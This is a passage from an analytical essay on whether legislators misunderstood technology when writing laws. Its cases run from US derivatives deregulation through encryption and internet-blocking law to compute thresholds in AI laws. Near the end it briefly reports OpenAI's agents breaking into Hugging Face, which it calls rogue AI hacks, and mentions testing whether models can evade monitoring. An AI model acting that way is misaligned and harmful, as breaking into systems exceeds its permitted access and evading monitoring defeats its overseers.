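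Marge Roukema, who chaired a Banking subcommittee, came closest to a plain factual error. She assured the House that the law would "in no way reduce" appropriate oversight, because bank regulators would still supervise the derivatives of financial institutions. That was a fair description of banks, but AIG sold its swaps through a separate financial unit, and state insurance supervisors did not regulate those swaps.

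Professional knowledge of derivatives did not make every member more cautious. Pat Toomey, who had worked in the business for seven years, praised the bill and wanted the Senate to extend its legal protection to swaps with retail customers. He could presumably explain a swap better than most of his colleagues, but his career may also have given him the industry's view of regulation. Comparing the votes of former financiers with those of other members would likewise measure the combined effect of knowledge, contacts, investments and beliefs. To isolate the effect of knowledge, a study would need members who had similar interests and opinions but differed in what they knew.

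### Applying the four conditions

The Act meets some of the conditions for a misunderstanding that shaped a law. Records document a false belief that large firms trading privately would protect themselves and one another well enough, which Greenspan stated most clearly. He was an adviser, not a legislator, but Thomas Ewing, the House sponsor, quoted him in the debate and said the working group's report had laid the groundwork for the bill. The exemption for wealthy and institutional traders also depended on that belief. Someone who thought such firms might take reckless risks would have had good reason to keep some limits on them, even while making their contracts enforceable.

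It is less clear that correct information was available. The auditor's report, Born's testimony and the near-failure of an investment fund had together shown Congress that one firm's derivatives could threaten many other firms. But nobody had shown that an insurer would sell tens of billions of dollars of protection on mortgages without reserves. Credit default swaps were a small part of the market at the time, as Greenspan later told the FCIC. Lawrence Summers, who had become Treasury secretary by 2000, said officials could not necessarily have foreseen the risks. Both men had a motive to say so. In *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, the law professor Lynn Stout (2011) replies that she and others did foresee them.

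Ideology, lobbying and deliberate choice are even harder to rule out. Born writes that Congress acted "knowingly", at the urging of large financial firms and their regulators. She also reports that the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis. That figure covers lobbying on all subjects, and most of the decade came after the vote, so it is better evidence of the industry's general power than of its influence on this Act. Robert Rubin, the former Treasury secretary, gave more specific evidence when he told the FCIC that he had personally agreed with Born but that the industry's opposition to regulation was insurmountable. If his memory is accurate, the officials' public agreement in 1998 hid a private doubt that legislators would have found useful to know about.

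The Act therefore does not qualify as a case of legislators' ignorance. The legislators who wrote it knew they were removing regulation, and they accepted experts' mistaken prediction of what would follow. Members who knew too little to judge for themselves relied on qualified advisers, as the argument for delegation recommends, but they had less excuse for ignoring the one regulator who had disagreed.

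### How much harm the exemption did

The FCIC majority's *Conclusions of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* calls the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Swaps reassured people who invested in bad mortgages, allowed several bets on the same mortgage securities, and connected large firms in ways that nobody could see once panic began. Stout goes further and argues that the law was the main cause of the crisis.

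Four of the ten commissioners dissented. In *Dissenting Statement*, Hennessey (2011) and two colleagues objected to explanations that relied on a single cause, such as unregulated derivatives. One of those colleagues, Bill Thomas (2011), said in *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services* that they had identified ten causes, each of them necessary. The fourth dissenter, Wallison, in his own *Dissenting Statement*, accused the majority of looking only for facts that fitted its initial assumptions, including that deregulation and derivatives were to blame.

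The Act's effect is also uncertain because the majority itself concluded that regulators had ample powers in many areas and chose not to use them. After Born left, the CFTC recommended exempting swaps, so it might have left AIG alone even if Congress had passed nothing. But the Act made it much harder for a later regulator to change course as the market grew more than sevenfold, to a face value of $672.6 trillion in June 2008. These doubts weaken the claim that the law caused the crisis, but they do not support the belief behind the law, since AIG's trading partners were professionals and still bought protection from a company that could not pay.

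### What changed in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires many swaps to go through a clearing house, which buys the swap from the seller and sells it to the buyer. The company that sold swaps on $1 billion of bonds would now have to make a deposit at the start and add to it as the bonds lost value. If it missed a payment, the clearing house could close its contracts while the loss was still small. This protects the seller's customers but creates a new institution whose failure would be disastrous.

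The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012) explains that companies outside finance may skip clearing when they use swaps to reduce ordinary business risks. Regulators may also exempt smaller financial institutions. Even exempt trades must be reported to a data repository or a regulator, so that officials can see who owes what to whom. Congress left much of the technical detail to the agencies, including which types of swaps must be cleared and how much firms must deposit.

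Legislators knew about clearing before the crisis. The 2000 House bill defined clearing organisations for derivatives and listed their use as a way to reduce risk to the financial system. It allowed firms to clear their swaps, and Dodd-Frank later required many firms to do so. Some members had also wanted to regulate the market earlier. At a U.S. Congress hearing in 2009 or 2010, one recalled proposing two amendments to do this, both of which were heavily defeated.

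Experience of the Act did not gradually change Congress's mind before 2008 either. Goodlatte (2005), in *CFTC Reauthorization Act of 2005*, told the House that every witness at two days of hearings that year had spoken well of the 2000 law. Congress later passed Dodd-Frank six months before the FCIC, the inquiry it had ordered, published its report. The crisis explains the timing far better than a slow improvement in understanding. Control of both chambers had also passed from Republicans to Democrats.

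Members may still have learned a good deal from AIG, whose failure to hold reserves was easier to understand than a warning about systemic risk. But their votes are not evidence that they did, because the experts had also changed their advice. Summers told the FCIC that the rules for derivatives had become "manifestly inadequate", and the CFTC chairman testified in July 2010 that derivatives had "played a central role" in the crisis. A member who understood nothing about swaps and followed the leading officials would have voted for the exemption in 2000 and for regulation in 2010.

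## Internet and encryption law: where technical errors entered the text

Congress followed the leading officials on derivatives, but on encryption and internet blocking, legislators have more often gone against specialists, who usually objected publicly before the vote. Those objections make it easier to apply the four conditions for judging whether a misunderstanding shaped a law.

### How end-to-end encryption works

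In end-to-end encryption, the two phones work out a shared key that the company carrying the message never learns. Suppose Anna wants to write to Ben:

1. Each phone picks a secret number and never sends it to anyone. Anna's is 6 and Ben's is 15.
2. Each phone raises 5 to the power of its secret number, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Anna's phone gets 8 and Ben's gets 19. The phones swap these results through the company's server.
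3. Anna's phone raises Ben's 19 to the power of 6, and Ben's phone raises Anna's 8 to the power of 15. After dividing by 23, both phones have a remainder of 2, which is their shared key.
4. Anna's phone scrambles the message with the key. The server passes on the scrambled text, and Ben's phone unscrambles it with the same key.

The server has handled 5, 23, 8 and 19, but never the secret numbers or the key. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trial and error. Real apps use numbers so large that no publicly known method could find it in a useful amount of time. If a court orders the company to hand over the conversation, the company can supply only scrambled text, and perhaps a record of who wrote to whom and when. To supply more, it would have to redesign the app.

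### Access for the police, and scanning on the phone

One way to redesign an encrypted messaging service for police access is key escrow, which stores a copy of every key where the police can get it with a warrant. Another is to have the server add the police to a conversation as a hidden participant. Both create a new way into private messages. A warrant requirement restrains honest officers, but not a thief who has copied the key store or a corrupt employee who can add participants.

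Capable attackers look for access built for the police, as two breaches of phone networks show. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into US phone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. Neither network used end-to-end encryption, so these cases do not show how often a messaging app with police access would be breached.

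Client-side scanning, which takes place on the device, does not involve the encryption keys. Before Anna's phone encrypts a photo, software reduces it to a fingerprint, a string of digits that barely changes if someone resizes the picture. It then compares the fingerprint with those of known child abuse images and reports any match. The photo is still encrypted when it is sent, so supporters can truthfully say that the encryption is intact. But people other than Anna and Ben can now find out what they sent, and whoever controls the list of fingerprints could add one for a political cartoon. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) cites cryptographers and security researchers who argued in 2021 that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

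Fingerprints only find images that someone has already identified. To find new ones, or adults grooming children, software has to classify unfamiliar material, and it makes more mistakes. If a service carries a billion photos a day and the software flags one innocent photo in 10,000, there will be 100,000 false alarms a day. As with the virus test question that most MPs got wrong, no one can work out from the error rate alone what share of the alarms are genuine.

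### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced a chip called Clipper that would encrypt telephone calls but allow police to decrypt them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had designed it. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into halves and gave to two agencies. During a call, the chip also transmitted a 128-bit block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could collect both halves, decrypt the block and listen to the call.

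The receiving chip would not work unless the block had a valid checksum, but the checksum was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. With 65,536 possible checksums, this would take a computer about 42 minutes on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police would recover a useless key.

Legislators did not make the technical error in Clipper, which was an executive-branch project and a voluntary standard. Its designers were among the best cryptographers in the world. Officials knew that criminals could buy other encryption, but hoped Clipper would become common enough that most would not bother. Few customers wanted a phone to which the government held the keys, and the project failed.

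Congress handled encryption policy rather well. In 1993 it asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the subject. The council's 16-member committee included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA, and 13 members received classified briefings. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the costs. The committee recommended that no law ban any form of encryption inside the United States and that the government try escrow on its own systems before promoting it to others. It also found that the public could debate the policy adequately without classified information. The House Intelligence Committee still approved a bill in 1997 that would have required police access to encryption sold in the country, but it never became law.

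### The Stop Online Piracy Act

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) was a 2011 House bill against foreign websites that offered pirated films or counterfeit goods. American courts could not easily reach these sites, so the bill let courts order American payment firms to stop processing payments to them and American internet providers to block their domain names.

The blocking relied on the domain name system (DNS). When someone types a web address, the computer looks up the matching numerical address on a DNS server, usually the internet provider's. Under a blocking order, the provider's server would not return that address for a pirate site. Early versions of the legislation would also have sent the user to a page with a notice from the attorney general.

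Five DNS engineers objected to this in May 2011, when it was part of the Senate's companion bill, in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* (Crocker, Dagon and colleagues, 2011). They explained that criminals also forge DNS answers, for example to send a bank's customers to a fake site. A security upgrade called DNSSEC prevents this by having the owner of each name sign the answer cryptographically. A browser that checks signatures rejects an unsigned answer. The provider cannot sign for the pirate site's owner, so the browser could not distinguish the government's redirection from an attack. They wrote that using redirection together with full DNSSEC "simply would not work".

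When a site is blocked without redirection, the browser gets no answer and cannot determine whether the cause is a court order, a fault or a hacker. A secure browser would try other servers until one answered, possibly one abroad that the order did not cover. Users could also switch to a foreign server by changing one setting, and some of those servers would belong to criminals. Crocker and colleagues supported the bill's aims and its restrictions on payments, but expected the filters to do little to reduce piracy.

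### What members said, and why the bill fell

The House Judiciary Committee debated SOPA on 15 December 2011. According to the committee's *Markup of H.R. 3261, Stop Online Piracy Act* (2011), the chairman, Lamar Smith, had removed the redirection requirement so that "no harm" could come to DNSSEC, but had kept the blocking. A new clause barred courts from requiring a provider to comply in a way that would impair the security or integrity of the domain name system.

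If the engineers were right that all mandatory blocking weakened security, this clause would have cancelled the orders the section was meant to authorise; otherwise it would have had no effect. A judge would have had to settle a question about browsers and name servers that the committee had declined to investigate.

Melvin Watt, the senior Democrat on the intellectual property subcommittee, said, "I am not the person to argue about the technology part of this." When the Republican Jason Chaffetz told him that qualified experts expected the bill to harm cybersecurity, Watt replied that he did not believe it. Chaffetz wanted to "bring in the nerds" for a hearing, as the committee's only hearing on the bill had included one opposing witness. Howard Berman, another Democrat, preferred to "show the seriousness of our intent by moving this bill forward".

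Watt's argument hardly depended on technology. He said people pick locks too, but nobody concludes that locks are pointless. Chaffetz answered that experts thought the bill would take the lock off altogether. This was the right point to argue about, but Watt didn't know enough about the technology to pursue it.

Supporters did have some technical advice. Bob Goodlatte, the subcommittee's chairman, quoted a network engineer and a think-tank analyst who rejected the security objections. He also pointed out that Paul Vixie, one of the five engineers, had helped add a blocking feature to the most widely used DNS software, and asked why the cable companies would back a bill that endangered their own networks. These were reasonable challenges, but the comparison with Vixie's feature leaves out users' motives. People looking for a free film have a reason to evade a filter, unlike people whose provider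 is blocking a site that would infect their computer.

The committee rejected an amendment to remove DNS blocking, as eWeek's *House Defeats Amendment to Drop DNS Blocking From Stop Online Piracy Act* (2011) reported. It met again the next day and scheduled a third session for 21 December, which it then postponed. In mid-January, Smith and the bill's Senate counterpart, Patrick Leahy, agreed to drop the blocking, and White House officials said they would not support tampering with the DNS. On 18 January, Wikipedia closed its English site for a day in protest, and more than seven million people signed a Google petition. Smith shelved the bill two days later.

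The redirection requirement is the closest of the clauses discussed here to an honest technical mistake. The engineers had published the correct information five months before the House bill appeared. The bill's sponsor dropped the requirement but kept everything else he wanted, though the bill never became law. The removal is also the best evidence that the drafters had not understood the conflict with DNSSEC, which they had no evident wish to break.

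The case against the rest of the blocking is weaker. Members kept it after hearing the objection, and they had strong support from the film and music industries. Some of the engineers' fears have also not come true. Courts in Britain and Australia have since ordered providers to block many pirate sites, partly through DNS, without obvious damage to the system. Browsers never widely adopted DNSSEC checks, relying on website certificates instead. The economists Danaher, Smith and Telang found that blocking one site in Britain achieved little, but that blocking many at once moved some users to legal services. This later evidence makes Watt's comparison with locks more reasonable than it sounded, though he could not have known it at the time.

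The engineers' paper had been public for eight months when the bill collapsed, but the anger of millions of users was new. The collapse therefore does not show that Congress learned how the DNS works.

### Australia's ban on "systemic weakness"

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets police and intelligence agencies ask technology companies for help or order them to give it. A "technical capability notice" requires a company to build a new means of helping. The Act forbids notices that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products or stop it from fixing one.

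Whether a notice is legal depends on the definition of a systemic weakness. The term means a weakness that affects "a whole class of technology", but excludes one selectively introduced into devices connected with a particular person. If the police wanted a suspect's encrypted messages, a notice ordering the company to weaken encryption for every user would be illegal, but one ordering it to send an altered update only to the suspect's phone might be legal.

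Engineers object that a tool for weakening one phone would generally work on every phone of that model, so its theft or misuse would endanger people not named in any notice. The company must also sign the false update as genuine, and users who learn of this may delay installing real security fixes. The Act partly addresses the objection by also barring help that would be likely to endanger the security of other people's information. As with SOPA's security clause, legislators turned the objection into a legal limit and left others to decide when an order crosses it.

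In July 2017 Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, said that the laws of mathematics were "very commendable" but that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". This is the quotation usually offered as proof of ignorance. Taken literally, it is absurd, because a statute cannot make a company read a message for which it has no key. Turnbull probably meant that the law could order the company to build a different app. He had been communications minister, had invested in an early internet provider and used encrypted messaging himself.

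Haste better explains the law's defects. Parliament passed it on 6 December 2018, the last sitting day of the year, with a large set of government amendments that members had hardly had time to read. The Labor opposition dropped its demand for further changes so that the police would have the powers over Christmas. In 2020, James Renwick, the official who reviews Australia's security laws, judged such powers necessary but recommended independent approval of compulsory notices and a clearer definition of systemic weakness. Agencies mostly used voluntary requests in the law's first years, and official reports for that period recorded no capability notices. The definition therefore remained untested in the situation it was written for, and nobody has shown that it rests on a false belief rather than a risk that legislators knowingly took.

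### Britain's Online Safety Act

Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material, including in private messages. The section does not mention encryption, but a company that cannot read its users' messages could comply only by scanning them on users' devices or giving up end-to-end encryption. Signal said it would leave Britain rather than do either.

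While the bill was in the House of Lords in July 2023, nearly 70 security and privacy researchers wrote an open letter to correct what they saw as misconceptions about it. They mainly argued that no technology can both keep a message confidential from third parties and share it with them. The government had already paid for five prototype scanning tools, and REPHRAIN, the academic centre that evaluated them, had warned that such tools would compromise privacy and lacked built-in safeguards against use for other kinds of surveillance. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, nevertheless said in August that technology in development would allow both encryption and access to abuse material.

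Whether she was wrong depends on what encryption is supposed to guarantee. People can have both if it only needs to protect messages in transit, because scanning on the phone leaves that protection in place, but not if it must ensure that only the sender and the recipient learn anything about the contents. Ministers tended to use the narrower meaning, while the public probably assumed the broader one.

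On 6 September the minister in the Lords, Stephen Parkinson, said that "a notice can only be issued where technically feasible" and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. If no such technology existed, Ofcom could not require it. Some newspapers reported this as a retreat, but the government said its position had not changed. The power to issue notices became law that October.

That statement makes it hard to attribute section 121 to ignorance. By the final vote, the government had publicly accepted that suitable technology might not exist, but it still wanted the power. It may have hoped that the threat would push companies to invest in scanning. Parliament was relying on future research that most of the relevant researchers expected to fail.

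By 2026, Ofcom still had no technology it could order anyone to use. Ofcom (2023, updated July 2026) says it gave ministers its final advice on accuracy in May and published guidance for companies. Before it can issue a notice, the secretary of state must approve minimum standards, and Ofcom or a body it appoints must then set up a process to accredit tools that meet them. The notice must also be necessary and proportionate. Index on Censorship argues in *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) that any such notice would in effect end encrypted messaging in Britain and breach the rights to privacy and free expression. Parliament left that question open, so the courts may have to decide it.

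### The case for access

Some of the strongest advocates of access are experts in encryption. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson were senior technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its cybersecurity arm. In 2018 they proposed the hidden participant as an alternative to weakening encryption itself. In a 2022 paper on child safety, they examined scanning on devices and found no reason why companies could not do it safely in many situations.

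Levy and Robinson point out that no widely used system is perfectly secure. Companies already accept some risk to offer features that users want, such as recovering a lost account, and their software already checks for viruses and spam. Levy and Robinson think society can weigh a carefully designed access system in the same way, by comparing the added risk with the harm it prevents. Police add that democracies have long allowed wiretaps and house searches with a warrant, and that encryption removes this power without a vote by any legislature.

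Child-protection groups argue that a child is harmed again every time someone shares a recording of the abuse, and that matching a file to a known image can lead the police to a person who is still abusing children. In 2023, companies sent about 36 million reports of suspected child exploitation, mostly from Facebook and Instagram, to the American clearing house that collects them. Many reports are duplicates or too vague to act on, so the number of children helped is far smaller. When a service encrypts its messages end to end, it can no longer search their contents on its servers, and some of those reports stop. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images, argues that matching against known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use. Someone can accept all the cryptographers' technical points and still think the risk is worth taking.

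The two sides often argue as if they disagreed about a single question:

| Question | Type | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Does police access add a way to attack the system? | Fact | Yes, and informed supporters accept this |
| How often would someone misuse it? | Fact | Breaches of phone networks show that it can happen, but give no rate for messaging apps |
| How often does scanning flag innocent people? | Fact | Rarely for known images, more often for new images and grooming |
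| Would offenders move to other apps? | Fact | Some would, but nobody knows what share |
| How much risk to everyone's privacy is one rescued child worth? | Value | Research can inform the answer but cannot supply it |
| May the state search people it does not suspect? | Value | Courts and legislatures must decide |

Legislators have misunderstood the technology if they get the first question wrong, but not if they answer it correctly and still vote for access, however strongly cryptographers object. Researchers who attribute every such vote to ignorance make the same mistake as ministers who attribute every objection to indifference to children.

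### The European scanning proposal

The European Union is debating a 2022 European Commission proposal that would let authorities order services to search for child abuse material, even in encrypted messages. Critics call it "chat control". The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on a final text.

Temporary EU rules let companies voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. In July 2026 the EU extended the rules until April 2028. Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026) reports that the Parliament insisted on excluding end-to-end encrypted messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan messages under these rules.

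The institutions also provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. They still disagreed about whom to search. Meister (2026) wrote in June, in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, that the Council wanted to let services scan all users, while the Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects. According to anoni.net's summary of a German diplomatic cable from November, at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wanted targeted searches, approved in advance, for known images only.

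The cable helps show what the governments understood. France's representative presented the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession to the Parliament. Diplomats don't usually seek credit for giving up something they think is harmless or impossible, so France probably understood that scanning encrypted messages would have been a real power that faced serious opposition.

Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports from a leaked document that Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of the year, has since proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan on users' phones. Nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat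 Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, a post by a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the proposal. The Internet Watch Foundation, however, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement, according to O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

Member states' ambassadors discussed the proposal on 2 December, and negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, although Reuter considered a deal far from certain. If they fail to agree, the temporary rules continue. A text that does not mention encrypted messages would not require anyone to scan them, but companies and courts would have to work out whether the law allows scanning, much as in Australia and Britain.

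### Section 230: a law that needed little technical knowledge

Legislators can write a durable internet law without knowing much about the internet. In 1991 a judge dismissed a defamation claim against CompuServe, an early online service that did not review what users posted. In 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy, another early service, could be sued for defamation over a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason to stop removing offensive material.

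Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to reverse this incentive. The House approved it by 420 votes to 4, when few Americans used the web, and it became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, and it can remove material in good faith without becoming liable for the rest.

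To write Section 230, Cox and Wyden had to understand how companies would respond to the threat of lawsuits, but not how data travels. The text prescribes no technology, so it applied without change to later search engines and social networks. Many people think that courts have read it too broadly and that it protects companies that profit from harmful posts. Congress narrowed it for sex trafficking in 2018. The dispute over the law is about who should be responsible for harm, and better knowledge of computers in 1996 would not have resolved it.

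Another part of the same Act made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. Website operators could defend themselves by checking users' ages, for instance with a credit card. The Supreme Court struck this part down in 1997, mainly because it restricted too much lawful speech between adults. The Court also noted that most non-commercial sites had no affordable way to check anyone's age. Congress passed both parts in a single Act, so its members' knowledge cannot explain why they fared differently. Unlike Section 230, the indecency rule depended on age-checking technology that most websites did not have.

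## AI law: technical assumptions that age

Section 230 did not prescribe any technology, so it needed no revision when new technology arrived. Some AI laws, however, depend on how much computation a company used to train a model. Legislators in Europe, California and New York each wrote a fixed number into law while AI was changing unusually fast.

### What training compute measures

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the main stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments:

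training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of computing operations used to train a model. It has practical advantages for a legislature. A company can estimate its training compute before it starts, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The figure is hard to hide because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips. Small firms and universities cannot afford such runs, so a high threshold exempts them.

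Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and the research group Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy for capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to find models that might be risky, then test them before deciding what precautions to require. The paper also advised updating the compute thresholds and combining them with other measures.

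### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to meet this criterion if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council vetoes the change.

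California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The state cannot add a model below that threshold, even if it proves dangerous. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

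New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close one loophole by covering some models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on the larger model's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed its own frontier law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

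### How fast the line goes out of date

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they came out. He attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, data and model designs, and expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

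In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still be above the line. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer under California law. But the state's requirement to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model would not apply to any Claude model below the line, however capable.

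*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate how quickly this happens. It places models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a developer needs only about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability a year later.

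Suppose a company trains a model with just over 10²⁶ operations. A later model trained with *k* times less compute should match it after this many months:

12 × ln(k) / ln(6)

For a model with a tenth of the compute, that is 12 × 2.303 / 1.792, or about 15 months. The last column of the table gives the result if efficiency only triples each year.

| Compute of the later model | Months to match, sixfold a year | Months to match, threefold a year |
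|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 10²⁵ | 15.4 | 25.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 30.8 | 50.3 |

At the sixfold rate, a model trained in December 2026 with about an eighth of California's compute threshold would match one trained exactly at the threshold when Newsom signed the law 14 months earlier. The real interval could be longer or shorter because the rate is an average. Some improvements help large models more than small ones, and two models with equal overall scores may differ in a dangerous skill such as hacking. But even at the slower rate, the threshold loses much of its meaning within about two years.

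### Too many models and too few

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more on training, ordinary models cross a threshold that only the best models once reached. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either raise such thresholds over time or deal with many qualifying models.

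Critics of the thresholds therefore want to move them in opposite directions. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. He warned that the bill, which sets the threshold at 10²⁵, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kaplan's figures support a lower threshold, since 10²⁶ misses models that are clearly at the frontier. Both objections can be right, because a single threshold can cover hundreds of unremarkable models and still miss an efficient, dangerous one.

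Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If it included every model within a factor of ten of that run, they expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. However, a developer with unusually efficient methods could still stay below it.

Replacing compute with another technical measure may only introduce a different error. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's counterexample from OpenAI's products. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss alone could have applied to the weaker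 model but not the stronger one. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including tests of finished models and of whether they can evade monitoring. Senior scientists at two leading companies therefore disagree about which proxy legislators could use instead of compute.

### A compromise that the drafters understood

The thresholds do not count as a misunderstanding that shaped a law, because the drafters acknowledged the weakness in the legislation. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to revise the threshold. The opening findings of California's SB 53 state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

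California's legislators had also heard the objection from Governor Newsom when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed a law that used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

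SB 53 was also harder to update than SB 1047, which would have had a state agency revise the definition every year. SB 53 provides only for recommendations. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. Lobbying may explain why the law gives no agency the power to revise the definition, but legislators may also have wanted to decide for themselves whom the law covers. Either explanation fits the record better than the idea that they didn't know how fast AI was improving.

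Some of the law's gaps have little to do with compute. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the omission a mistake. SB 53 generally requires a company that loses control of a model to report it only if someone dies or is injured, so a lower compute threshold would probably not have helped. Newsom responded in September 2026 by ordering new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

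### The European draft of 2021

The first draft of the EU Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, contained a more serious technical assumption. It classified AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for sorting job applications was high-risk and a spam filter was not. This works for a product with one use, but a general-purpose model can do both jobs, and its developer need not choose between them. If a small firm adapted such a model to sort applications, the draft would have made the firm responsible for documenting training data it had never seen.

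Information about general-purpose AI models was available when the European Commission drafted the AI Act. OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could write, translate and answer questions, in mid-2020, and the Commission had taken advice from a group of 52 AI experts before it wrote the draft. But few businesses were using such models yet, and the draft did not mention them.

EU lawmakers began revising the draft AI Act to address general-purpose systems well before most people had heard of the problem. In November 2021 the Council's Slovenian presidency suggested an article on these systems, though it would have exempted most of them. The Council's position of December 2022 applied some of the high-risk duties to them. The Council adopted it six days after the release of ChatGPT, too soon for the chatbot to have prompted it. The Parliament added separate duties for the underlying models in June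 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European developers. The final compromise in December 2023 set basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk.

The EU draft's assumption that every AI system has an intended purpose is a better candidate for a misunderstanding than the compute threshold. The draft's structure depended on that assumption, and the institutions changed the structure once the difficulty was clear. But officials had written the draft, and the elected Parliament helped correct it. The EU's slowness also helped. If the institutions had passed the draft within a year, the law would not have clearly covered the models that soon dominated the industry.

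### Colorado's postponed law

Colorado's AI law of May 2024 covered systems that make, or help make, important decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The companies using the systems also had to assess the risks and tell people when AI was involved. The law had no compute threshold. Its duties depended on the type of decision rather than the model's size, so more efficient training could not make them obsolete.

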